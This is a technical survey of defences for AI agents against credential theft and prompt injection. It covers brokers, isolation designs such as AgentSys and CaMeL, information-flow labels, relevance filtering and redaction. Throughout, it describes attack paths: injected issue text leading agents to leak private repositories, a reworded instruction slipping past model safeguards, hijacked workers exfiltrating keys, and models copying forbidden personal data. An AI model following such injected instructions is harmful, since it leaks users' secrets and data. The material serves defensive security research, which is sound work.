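The user also needs a way to hand over the password without typing it into the chat. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the model can name the credential it needs and give a reason. The user then types the value into a masked prompt, and the software writes it straight to the store. The user also has to delete the old copies from the settings file, where the agent could still read them.

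### Keys the agent can print

Developers often put keys in environment variables rather than in the prompt. This keeps the values out of the first request, but any code the agent runs can still read them. An injected command can send a key straight to the attacker without the value ever entering the context, so keeping the key out of the context would not prevent the theft.

| Where the key is | When the model sees it | What an attacker needs to steal it |
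|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | From the first request | One tool call that sends it out |
| In an environment variable | When a command prints it | One command that reads and sends it |
| In a broker | Only if a reply repeats it | A flaw in the broker or the service |

Anthropic's managed agents originally ran Claude's code in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker who got the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic then moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Giving them fewer permissions instead would have meant guessing what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and such guesses go out of date as models improve.

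A secrets manager, which is software for storing credentials securely, doesn't keep a secret from the agent if the developer then copies it into the agent's environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code the agent writes can read it there. OpenAI leaves one key readable in the sandbox, but that key can only connect environments to OpenAI's service. OpenClaw offers both storage that the agent can read and storage that it can't, and warns that an agent can print, transmit or save the values in its readable environment.

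The harness also needs a key to call the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system that keeps this key in a separate container beside the agent. The agent sends its model requests to a local address, where a proxy adds the key and forwards them. According to the paper, an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but does not get the key. The proxy also limits how often the agent can call, where it can send requests and how large they can be.

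Coding agents are harder to separate from credentials because they need many of the machine's files. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically on software projects, the harness gives the agent a read-only view of the whole file system and covers selected folders with empty ones (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026). The agent can still use compilers and scripts, but a credential is hidden only if GitHub has covered the folder that contains it.

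### What a stolen handle is worth

A connector's name can be public, because the broker decides who may use the connector. Other designs give the agent a random handle for each permission or piece of protected data, which a thief must not be able to guess or use. Jin and colleagues tie each handle to one session and one connection, with an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls, so a handle copied into a public comment would be useless to anyone who read it there.

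*SecureClaw* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for handles that replace protected data. If the agent's software sees only random handles, an attacker who controls all of that software learns nothing about the values themselves, apart from permitted details about them, unless a guess hits a live handle. For handles of k random bits, with N live handles and q guesses, the chance of a hit is at most

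qN / 2ᵏ

The chance that any of a million guesses matches one of a thousand live 128-bit handles is about 3 in 10³⁰. This argument covers only data that SecureClaw keeps behind handles, and SecureClaw also has a step for deliberately releasing a value.

Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal with scripted scenarios in which a prompt was designed to extract an API key. The key leaked in every trial of the two setups that gave it to the agent directly, and in none with CapSeal. All three setups completed every legitimate request, and CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request. The scenarios confirm that the broker withholds the key, but because they were scripted, they show little about how a live agent would behave. They also don't show whether CapSeal's limits on *using* a key help, because no unauthorised use succeeded in any setup.

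### The five-stage exposure chain

Kenney and colleagues divide the path from a misplaced credential to lasting damage into five stages:

| Stage | What happens | Effect of a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Someone puts a reusable secret in a prompt, file or tool definition | Removes the need to do so |
| Propagation | The secret spreads to the context, logs, memory and generated code | Leaves nothing to copy |
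| Trigger | An injection, malicious tool or model error prompts disclosure or misuse | Prevents most disclosure but not misuse |
| Execution | The credential authorises an action such as deleting or publishing data | None by itself |
| Persistence | A long-lived credential keeps working outside the session | None for a copy that has escaped |

The broker eliminates the first two stages only if the agent cannot reach any reusable credential. In the 40-request session, the number of requests containing credentials would then fall from 37 to zero.

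The model provider may still store the credentials. Anthropic runs both the model and the credential store for its Slack agents, so its customers have to trust that store. Keeping credentials in a store is better than scattering copies through conversation logs, but attackers can break into such stores too, as they did at Hugging Face.

Persistence matters because stolen credentials often still work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 89.6% of the credentials that agent skills leaked were immediately exploitable. A broker makes a credential easier to replace because only one copy needs changing, but someone still has to replace it.

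### Sixteen probes of a vault

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments inside Corvic's Python sandbox, one with a connector to GitHub and the other with a connector to FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic database. They ran 16 probes and wrote down the expected outcome of each in advance.

One probe made a GitHub request that required a login. The request succeeded even though the code contained no credential and set no authorisation header, the part of a web request that often holds one. This showed that the sandbox had a working connection, without which it would also have leaked nothing.

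The other probes looked for ways the credential could escape. The researchers found no credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, and none of the 12 common credential files they looked for existed. They contacted three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and no credential came back. OpenAI's API rejected a request because it had no login, so the vault hadn't attached the GitHub credential to a request to another company. All 16 probes had the expected outcome.

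The call to FRED failed because the connector put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. This failure was scored separately. The key didn't leak, but the agent couldn't get the data. A developer in a hurry might then paste the key into the prompt.

Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's product with 16 probes, too few to estimate how often it fails. They didn't repeat the trials. They also didn't test approved sites under an attacker's control or redirects, in which one site forwards a request to another. Their search relied partly on known credential formats, so it could have missed a credential in an unusual format. They didn't run a prompt-injection benchmark against the vault, and they call doing so the most valuable next step.

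They instead rated eight threats with and without a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of 1 to 5:

| Threat | Without vault | With vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
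| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are expert judgements that rank the threats, not probabilities, so a fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean that injection becomes half as likely. Over-privileged connectors have the highest remaining score because a vault doesn't change what a credential permits, so a token that can delete a project can still do so. Kenney and colleagues write that this threat and indirect injection change least, but in their own table injection falls by 13 points, a larger drop than four of the other threats show. Injection still has the second-highest score with the vault in place.

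### Harmful calls with valid credentials

If the four credentials exist only in a broker, the attacker in the 40-request session can no longer collect them. But the instructions on the issue page could still lead the agent to upload a sabotaged package. The broker would attach the password because the request is going to the right server.

GitHub anticipated this kind of misuse. Its workflows hold an agent's changes until the agent has finished. Ordinary code then checks whether the developer allowed each type of change, whether there are too many changes, and whether their text contains secrets or other unwanted content.

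These precautions didn't prevent an attack that the security company Noma disclosed in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma's researchers disguised an issue as a colleague's routine request and posted it in a public project. The agent followed the hidden instructions, read a file from a private project and posted its contents as a public comment. The model's safeguards blocked the instruction when it appeared alone, but a small change of wording got around them.

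Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) points out that the attackers needed no credentials. Checking the destination isn't enough to prevent such a leak, because the private text went to GitHub, where the agent was supposed to post. A filter for passwords wouldn't normally block the text either, because it was an ordinary README. The researchers used their own projects and a workflow with broad permissions, so the test doesn't show that every GitHub workflow is vulnerable.

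*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether they may do what they ask. A broker that only attaches credentials handles authentication. In Noma's attack, the agent had permission to read the private project, but the stranger whose instructions it followed did not. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should therefore check each tool call against what the user delegated and consider where the instruction came from. They also identify the harder problem of limiting the combined effect of many calls that are each permitted.

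Giving the agent less authority for each task can reduce the damage. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker issues a new, short-lived token whenever one agent passes work to another. The token covers only that piece of work, and no other agent can use it. If Noma's agent had held a token for only the public project, it couldn't have read the private one. The package upload is harder to protect this way, because the task requires the permission that the attacker wants to misuse. Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring human approval for actions such as publishing and deleting.

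### Data the model has to read

A handle can replace a password because the agent can use the password without the model seeing it. But the model has to read an email to summarise it, and has to see a customer's circumstances to adapt a letter to them. Once the model has this data, it can copy the data into any tool call.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested how often models do this when a policy forbids it. They gave each model an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to write a tool call for a neutral product offer. In most sessions, the context also contained an untrusted memo claiming the offer required these details. They ran every combination of six pressure levels and four privacy policy levels once on each of five DeepSeek and Claude models, for a total of 120 sessions. They recorded the arguments the models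 wrote but didn't send them anywhere.

At least one forbidden detail appeared in half of the sessions. Stricter policies helped:

| Policy shown to the model | Sessions with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Don't send these four details | 14 of 30 |
| Don't send them, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 |

When a model disclosed any of the four details, it copied an average of 3.25 of them. Neither DeepSeek model disclosed any under the strictest policy, but the three Claude models did so in 8 of 18 sessions. Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have reliably revealed the disclosures, since some models disclosed details without mentioning a conflict or an exception.

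The first row should be considered separately because those models had no visible rule to break. When a rule was stated, the rate was 40 in 90. The lowest pressure level also had no memo, and Dong and colleagues don't report results by pressure level, so we can't tell how many disclosures the memos caused. The comparison between models is uncertain too. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 5 of 24 sessions, but the researchers could recover arguments from only 14 of its replies. The results come from one artificial task, and the rates could be quite different on another.

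A model might also use a forbidden detail without copying it, for example by offering a more expensive product to someone with a higher income. Dong and colleagues looked for this in 60 more calls to the two DeepSeek models and found no evidence of it. When the policy allowed the models to choose a product by income, they did so every time, which suggests the test could have detected this kind of use.

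Dong and colleagues propose checking the arguments after the model writes them and before the harness runs the call. Their rule depends on the data, its source, the task's purpose, the destination and the argument field. A customer's occupation might be allowed in a support request but not in a marketing one, even if both tools have a field for it. CapSeal's check of a request's structure wouldn't make this distinction, because the forbidden details still fit the fields.

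In a small replay test, the monitor blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed all three permitted ones. The test used prepared calls with complete labels, so it confirms that the program applies its rules but doesn't measure how well it would protect a live agent. The monitor recognises exact values and conversions that a developer has registered, such as converting an income to a product tier. If the model describes a customer's income in its own words, the monitor can miss it.

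## Does keeping raw tool output out of the main context stop prompt injection?

A harness can send the raw text of a stranger's email or bug report to a second model, and give the model that chooses the agent's actions only what it needs from that text. In tests, this has cut the success rate of injections to a few percent or less. Some attacks still get through when the second model can send text back, and designs that allow no text back usually complete far fewer tasks.

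### Two patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent, all based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action after a model has read it. Two of these patterns work by controlling what the model that takes actions can see.

Context minimization removes text from the context once it has served its purpose. In one example, a user asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions meant to extract a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query for the latest offers. The harness then deletes the message, and the model writes its answer from the query results. The user's instructions could still have influenced the query, but the user would gain little from this because the query only looks up offers.

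The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model and a quarantined one. The privileged model receives the user's instructions and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Suppose the agent must email an address that appears on a web page. The quarantined model finds the address, and an ordinary program stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model writes a tool call with VAR1 as the recipient, and the program substitutes the real address just before the tool runs. A credential broker handles passwords in much the same way, but it hides them because they are valuable rather than because they might contain instructions.

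An injection on the page never reaches the privileged model. But it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the email then goes to the attacker. The privileged model also can't make any decision that depends on text it doesn't see. For example, a coding agent that can't read a bug report has to guess which file to fix.

### How AgentSys handles a tool call

AgentSys, the system that Wen and colleagues built, lets selected information return to the main agent. A tool call takes four steps:

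1. The main agent chooses a tool and declares the fields it will accept back, with a type for each. For a contact lookup, it might declare a name and an email address, both as text. It does this before seeing any output, so hostile output can't persuade it to ask for more.
2. The harness runs the tool and gives the raw output to a worker, a short-lived agent with its own context. The worker also receives the declared fields and a brief record of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request or the main agent's history.
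3. The worker extracts the fields and returns them as JSON, a standard format for named values.
4. Ordinary code checks that the reply is valid JSON and adds it to the main context. The harness discards the raw output and the worker's reasoning.

A worker can call more tools if it needs them, and each of those calls gets its own worker. This makes AgentSys more flexible than a design whose reading model has no tools, but a worker may also try to act on an injection it has read. A separate model, the validator, therefore compares the worker's proposed call with the user's request. It checks only calls that could change something, such as sending a message or deleting a file. If it refuses one, another model, the sanitizer, deletes anything resembling an instruction from the raw output, and the worker starts again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the worker returns an error.

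The AgentSys validator never sees raw tool output, but it sees the arguments of the proposed call. An attacker who hijacks a worker may be able to influence the validator through those arguments. The validator also doesn't check the main agent's own calls, so if an injected instruction reaches the main context, AgentSys has no further check to stop the main agent from following it.

### What a text field can carry

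Wen and colleagues describe the returned values as "schema-validated", but the main agent accepts any object that parses as JSON. The declared fields guide the worker, but the code doesn't enforce them, so a hijacked worker could add an extra field.

Even strict enforcement of the output format could still let an injected instruction through. If the main agent asks for a name as text, the worker can return "Alice" followed by an instruction to ignore the user, and the whole string is valid text. A program can use JSON to find where each value begins and ends, but a model reads the value as words, like everything else in its context.

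*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) measured how often injected text crosses such a boundary. One agent summarised untrusted content as JSON and another acted on the summary. Injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries, yet no attack succeeded. Separating the agents alone gave a 323-fold improvement, and the JSON format removed the few remaining successes. But none of the attacks had been designed to survive summarising, and one that was might have worked.

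Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, ban free text from the quarantined agent's output to keep injected instructions from reaching the main agent. The quarantined agent can return only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. They also limit how many values it can return, because a long enough series could encode a message.

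One of their test agents fixes bugs from public reports, much like the agent in the 40-request session:

1. The quarantined agent reads the report and returns a bug category, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious code regions. It identifies each region by a file number and line numbers.
2. A planner that hasn't seen the report uses this list to explore a clean copy of the project and write three possible plans.
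3. A quarantined judge that has seen the report chooses a plan by number.
4. The privileged agent receives the chosen plan and the list of regions, and writes the fix.

An instruction to create a backdoor file can't fit into any of these fields. Jacob and colleagues tested the design on 180 real bug reports and on a shopping agent and a calendar agent, and report that attacks never succeeded against the protected versions. However, their definition of an attack excludes false information. A false report could still send the agent to the wrong lines or lead the judge to pick the worst of the three plans.

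The shopping agent limits the damage from false information by combining reviews. The quarantined agent gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews, so one hostile review among many barely changes the medians. This wouldn't help a coding agent that has only one bug report, especially if the key detail is an error message that no number or category can express.

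### How much does isolation contribute?

Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys in AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini and removed its parts to see what each one contributed:

| Version | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% |
| Validator and sanitizer, no isolation | 62.49% | 50.19% | 8.62% |
| Isolation alone | 56.10% | 52.61% | 2.19% |
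| Isolation and validator | 57.66% | 52.53% | 1.54% |
| Isolation, with every output sanitized | 50.85% | 53.16% | 0.18% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% |

Isolation alone reduced successful attacks by about 93%, compared with 72% for the validator and sanitizer without isolation. This is good evidence that keeping raw output away from the main agent weakens injections.

Sanitizing every output stopped the most attacks but also deleted information the agent needed. The full system sanitizes only after the validator rejects a call, which reduces utility much less.

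It's less clear why benign utility is eight points higher in the full system than with isolation alone. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to recovery from contaminated output, but benign runs contain no injections to recover from. The validator may have blocked some of the workers' own mistakes, and some of the difference may be chance, since AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks.

The small gain over the undefended agent is also doubtful, because the percentages give equal weight to four kinds of task, although some kinds have many more tasks than others. Of all 97 tasks, the undefended agent completed 66 and AgentSys completed 64. AgentSys therefore did about as well on this model but used roughly four times as many tokens.

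The comparison of attack rates is also flawed. On office tasks, the undefended agent's percentages are consistent with a set of 240 attacks and those for AgentSys with a set of 560, so the two probably faced different attacks. This can't explain the overall result, because the undefended agent's average attack success rate would still have been 26% even if it had resisted every attack on office tasks.

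### The 40-request session with workers

If the agent in the 40-request session used AgentSys, one worker would read the settings file and return only the credential the main agent asked for, and another would read the issue page. The raw page and the four credentials would never be in the main context together, whereas without AgentSys they were both there for 30 requests. However, the worker that reads the settings file is also a model, so a commercial provider running it would still receive all four credentials.

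The worker that reads the issue page is the most exposed part of the system. If the attacker's instructions take it over, it can open the settings file without the validator's approval, because reading a file changes nothing. A nested worker would then return whichever credentials the hijacked worker requested. The hijacked worker could send them out by fetching a web address that contains them. AgentSys uses a model to decide which tools can change something, and treats unclear cases as if they can. If that model labels web fetching as read-only, the validator doesn't check the call.

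### Newer models and adaptive attackers

Wen and colleagues repeated their AgentDojo test with five other models:

| Model | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, AgentSys | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.54% | 64.36% | 30.66% | 0.78% |
| GPT-4o | 70.86% | 76.68% | 51.68% | 2.54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.75% | 74.87% | 3.79% | 0.28% |
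| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.31% | 84.12% | 7.84% | 1.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.49% | 72.68% | 36.90% | 4.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.15% | 26.40% | 14.11% | 3.45% |

AgentSys reduced successful attacks on all six models, but its value depends heavily on the model. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro much harder to attack and lowered its utility by less than two points. GPT-5.1, the newest model, already resisted 96% of the attacks without a defence, and AgentSys lowered its utility by ten points.

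These tests don't show that a strong model can do without isolation, because they used AgentDojo's standard attack, whose wording is fixed and public. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to an attack can get it past many defences that do well against fixed wording, and that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

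Wen and colleagues therefore tried two attacks designed for AgentSys, again with GPT-4o-mini. The first used an instruction to the worker to add an extra named value to its reply, which exploits the loose check on returned fields, and succeeded 1.43% of the time. The second used PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites the injection after each failure, and succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% of the time on banking tasks. These rates are far below the 30.66% without a defense, but nearly 7% is still high for an agent that can move money.

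In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten other defences with an automated attacker they had developed. A model is given the results of earlier injections, guesses the kind of defence and writes a new injection, up to six times for each target. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, from 0% to 28.0%. Against DRIFT, which limits the agent to a plan based on the user's request, the rate rose only from 2.6% to 6.4%. In general, defences that restricted actions resisted the attacks better than those that looked for suspicious wording.

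Two of AgentSys's developers worked on AutoDojo, but AgentSys wasn't among the ten defences AutoDojo tested. Testing it would be useful because AutoDojo's attacker could search for wording that passes through a worker's extraction and still influences the main agent.

### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the dual-model pattern. Its privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before seeing any untrusted text. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a manager, the program reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to the manager's address. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and enforces rules about where it may go.

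An injection in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, because the program has already fixed the steps and the recipient. But the injection can still change the text of the email, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out.

In tests by Wen and colleagues, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed 29.97% of tasks when there was no attack, less than half the undefended agent's rate, and used about seven times as many tokens. It completed slightly more tasks under attack, 33.39%, which suggests that differences of a few points in these results may be noise.

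Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL with five models on three of AgentDojo's four kinds of task. It was the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced benign utility the most on four of the five models. Both sets of results come from outside teams, whose models and rules may differ from those CaMeL's developers used, so they don't replace the developers' own results.

### Is 0% worth half the tasks?

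The best argument for CaMeL is that rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker. Ma and colleagues describe this immunity as structural, as long as CaMeL's rules are correct. AgentSys relies on models to leave injections out of their replies, so some wording may always get through. If an attacker posted the same message in a thousand projects and AgentSys's 0.78% attack success rate held there, about eight of the attacks would succeed. For an agent that makes payments or publishes software, those eight could do more harm than hundreds of unfinished tasks.

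But a low attack success rate can also mean that the agent does very little. IsolateGPT, another defence in Wen and colleagues' comparison, had an attack success rate of 0% but completed only 6.25% of its tasks. A developer whose agent fails at most of its tasks may turn the protection off.

Many useful requests are also hard to plan before reading anything. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. A request to change an address to a stated one specifies everything, while "do everything on my to-do list" leaves the agent to get its actions from the list. A program written before anyone has read the list can't contain those actions. Without a defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of the fully specified tasks and 87.5% of those that left the action open. CaMeL therefore can't do much of the work in which injections are most dangerous.

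*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that complete separation would break the agent's work, because documentation, skills and messages from other people are supposed to guide the agent. An attacker can also make a harmful request look appropriate by misrepresenting who sent it or what is normally allowed. In one experiment, automated attacks of this kind succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while fixed attacks had succeeded less than 1%.

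A developer can choose different designs for different tasks. An agent could read and summarise with AgentSys-style workers, and use a fixed program whenever it pays someone or publishes a package. The agent in the 40-request session could upload its package with a fixed program, since the user chose the server before the agent read the issue page. But the program wouldn't check the code inside the package, which the issue page could have influenced.

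### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tracking is a form of information-flow control, an older security technique in which each piece of data has a label that limits where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels data by confidentiality (public or secret) and integrity (trusted or untrusted), the same two labels suggested earlier for token tiers. The four credentials in the settings file would be secret, and the issue page would be untrusted.

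When a model combines several inputs, its output is secret if any input was secret, and untrusted if any input was untrusted. *SPA* (2026) applies this rule to summaries, so a quarantined model can't turn an attacker's email into trusted text by rewriting it. *SPA* also labels decisions. If the agent uploads a package only when it reads on an untrusted page that the tests passed, the upload counts as influenced by untrusted data, even though it contains no text from the page. Jacob and colleagues would let that yes-or-no answer through without that label.

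The rule can quickly make an agent useless. If the harness in the 40-request session gave the whole context a single label, the context would become secret at request 4 and untrusted at request 11, and would stay both. A rule against publishing from an untrusted context would then block even a legitimate upload. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the dual-model pattern avoids this by keeping untrusted text in separate variables, so the planning model's context stays trusted.

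Labels can also give the reading model more freedom. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the ELBA system lets a subagent keep its tools and restricts them only after the subagent reads untrusted data. ELBA and CaMeL both resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks, but they did so even with their policies switched off, so the test can't measure how much protection the policies add.

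*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies two difficulties with labels. A model mixes its inputs as it reads, so developers have to decide which parts of a context to label separately. Agents also sometimes need to follow a stranger's documentation or release part of a secret, and strict labels prevent both unless a person approves an exception.

Labels can also prevent leaks that involve no injection. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested an attack in which someone shares a document with an agent and invites it to fill in its section. The agent may add private information because the invitation looks like ordinary teamwork. Their defence, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner and, outside the agent's context, checks every outgoing message and shared document. It cut the leak rate for this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. Agents using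 FlowSeal completed 72.4% of benign tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The tests excluded prompt injection, so these figures don't show how well FlowSeal would resist it.

### Filtering by relevance

A harness can also filter the text without a second language model. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) keeps only the passages most relevant to the user's question. It relies on injections being off topic, such as an instruction in a document about architecture to write a shoe advertisement, and doesn't try to recognise attacks.

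MINE splits the text into passages of at least 50 characters, usually at the ends of sentences. A small model then turns the question and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. MINE looks for a set of passages C that maximises

−½ log(1 − s²) − αV

where s is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen passages, and V measures how far the passages are from that average. The first term rewards relevance to the question, and the second penalises passages that don't fit with the others. The constant α, which Phan and colleagues set to 0.4, controls the size of the penalty. Checking every possible set would take too long, so MINE gives each passage a weight, adjusts the weights over 20 steps and keeps the passages with the highest ones.

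Phan and colleagues tested MINE by asking models questions about documents that contained injections. The long documents averaged about 4,000 words. With Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, the results were:

| Documents and attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MINE | Correct answers, MINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, fixed attacks | 70.49% | 0.55% | 91.93% |
| Long, fixed attacks | 75.53% | 0.43% | 89.25% |
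| Short, adaptive attack | 90.20% | 4.76% | 85.45% |
| Long, adaptive attack | 98.85% | 23.20% | 65.13% |

Much of the protection comes from the penalty for scattered passages. Fixed attacks on short documents still succeeded 7.64% of the time when passages were chosen only by their similarity to the question.

The adaptive attacker knew exactly how MINE works and planted two passages on the document's topic, one near each end. This succeeded nearly a quarter of the time on long documents, because a passage can be both relevant and hostile. MINE also keeps 40 passages from a long document but only 5 from a short one, which may make planted text in long documents more likely to be kept. Phan and colleagues still call MINE the only usable defence in this test. A trained detector stopped every attack on the long documents, but the model then answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly.

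MINE also worked against injections in tool output. On InjecAgent, it cut the attack success rate on the same model from 96.50% to 2.06% of valid responses, but the share of responses in the required format fell from 98.80% to 90.20%.

If the small model runs on the user's machine, the provider never receives the passages that MINE discards. AgentSys lacks this protection when a commercial provider runs its workers. But Phan and colleagues didn't test whether MINE removes credentials, and they warn that it may split code and structured data badly because it is designed for ordinary sentences. A settings file has few sentences, so all four credentials could fall in one passage, and MINE would then keep or discard them together.

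## What does a final redaction pass catch, and what does it miss?

MINE keeps or discards whole passages, which is too coarse for a settings file where a password may be one line above a port number the agent needs. A redaction pass scans the text for individual values that look like credentials and removes or replaces them before the request goes to the provider. Unlike a credential broker, it can catch a password that nobody knew was there, such as one in an error message. But it protects only the credentials it recognises, and in a recent comparison the best dedicated scanner missed about a fifth of the real ones.

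### Where to put the pass

A developer can run the redaction pass in the harness, in the layer that opens files for the agent, or at a gateway (a server that forwards requests from many programs to model providers). In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) describe a redaction system that can run in any of these places, but they prefer the harness. The harness can distinguish tool output from tool calls, so it can hide a value from the model and restore it when a tool needs it. A gateway protects every program that sends requests through it, but it receives only the finished request and can't easily determine which tool will need which value.

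Inside the harness, the pass can scan each tool output as it arrives or the whole request just before it goes out. Scanning only tool output misses credentials elsewhere in the request. *Soei* (2026) describes a system for recording what coding agents do, and its developers searched the logs of 45 real sessions from one workstation. They found 1,326 records with credential-like strings across 16 sessions. Of these, 654 were the agent's own messages, 628 were tool arguments and 44 were the user's prompts. None were tool outputs, perhaps because the logs didn't keep them.

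Many of the 1,326 matches may be harmless, but 208 had the exact format of a known token type. Those 208 records contained only five different tokens, each appearing in about 42 records on average. If a pass had replaced the five tokens when they first arrived, the agent would have repeated the replacements instead.

Secrets can also return to the context after leaving it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes an agent whose gateway logs every tool call to a file, including the arguments. If the user later asks what calls the agent made, the agent reads the log, bringing the credentials back into its context. Scanning a project's stored files can miss leaks too. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that an agent can leak a secret through temporary output that nobody saves in a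 form a scanner could check.

The safest arrangement is to scan all new text, whatever its source, before adding it to the history. The harness should also scan text before shortening it. If it first cuts a 50,000-token log to an excerpt, the cut may split a key, and the remaining part may match no pattern. The harness should also replace each secret with the same text every time, so that the provider can keep using its cache.

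### How a scanner recognises a secret

Many services start their keys with fixed characters, such as AKIA for Amazon's cloud and ghp_ for GitHub. Chen and colleagues used such prefixes and other fixed markers, such as the line that opens a private key file, in their study of agent skills. These patterns are quick to check and rarely match ordinary text, but they miss passwords that people make up, because those have no fixed prefix.

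Scanners can also look for strings that seem random. They usually measure this with entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. A string of 32 different characters scores 5 bits per character, and one that repeats a single letter scores 0. The password "Summer2024" scores 2.92 bits. So does the word "repository", because both have ten characters, two of which appear twice. A threshold low enough to catch the password would therefore flag ordinary words as well.

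A redaction pass can use the surrounding syntax to detect a password that looks like a word. In a database address, for example, the password comes between a colon and an @ sign. SlotGuard has rules for such addresses, login headers, command options and environment variable assignments.

A small language model on the user's machine can recognize meanings that rules miss. SlotGuard can use one to suggest text to hide, and ordinary code then checks that the text appears in the input. On 30 test filenames, the rules alone found 40% of the sensitive ones and flagged no harmless ones. Adding the model raised the share found to 100%, with about one false alarm for every five correct detections. The test covered filenames rather than credentials. The model also took about 0.74 seconds per call, while the rules typically processed a whole agent turn in about 14 microseconds. SlotGuard runs the model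 separately to avoid slowing the agent down, but a request sent before the model finishes may still contain the secret.

A model can also sort real secrets from false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.9852 for a small model trained for this task. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of secrets found. Half of the 3,000 test strings were secrets, but secrets are much rarer in real text. If one candidate in 100 is a secret, a model that catches 98.5% of secrets and wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless strings will produce about 60% false alarms. All the test strings also came from a pattern search, so the score doesn't account for secrets that the patterns missed.

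### Passwords in commands, split values and encodings

The command `mysql -u app -pSummer2024 orders` opens a database using a password that has no prefix and low entropy, and that directly follows the option `-p`. A rule that hides whatever follows `-p` would also hide a port number in an `ssh` command and a folder name in a `mkdir` command, so the scanner has to know what `-p` means in each program. Apiiro found many database passwords in Claude Code's saved commands. Chen and colleagues found 110 cases in which skills passed credentials insecurely, for example in commands or web addresses.

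Xia and Park give a harder example from their own logs. An agent debugging an experiment listed the running programs, and the list included the full command that had started one of them. The command contained an Azure key as a fallback value, to be used only if an environment variable was empty. A scanner that expects a simple assignment such as `api_key=value` can miss a key in that position.

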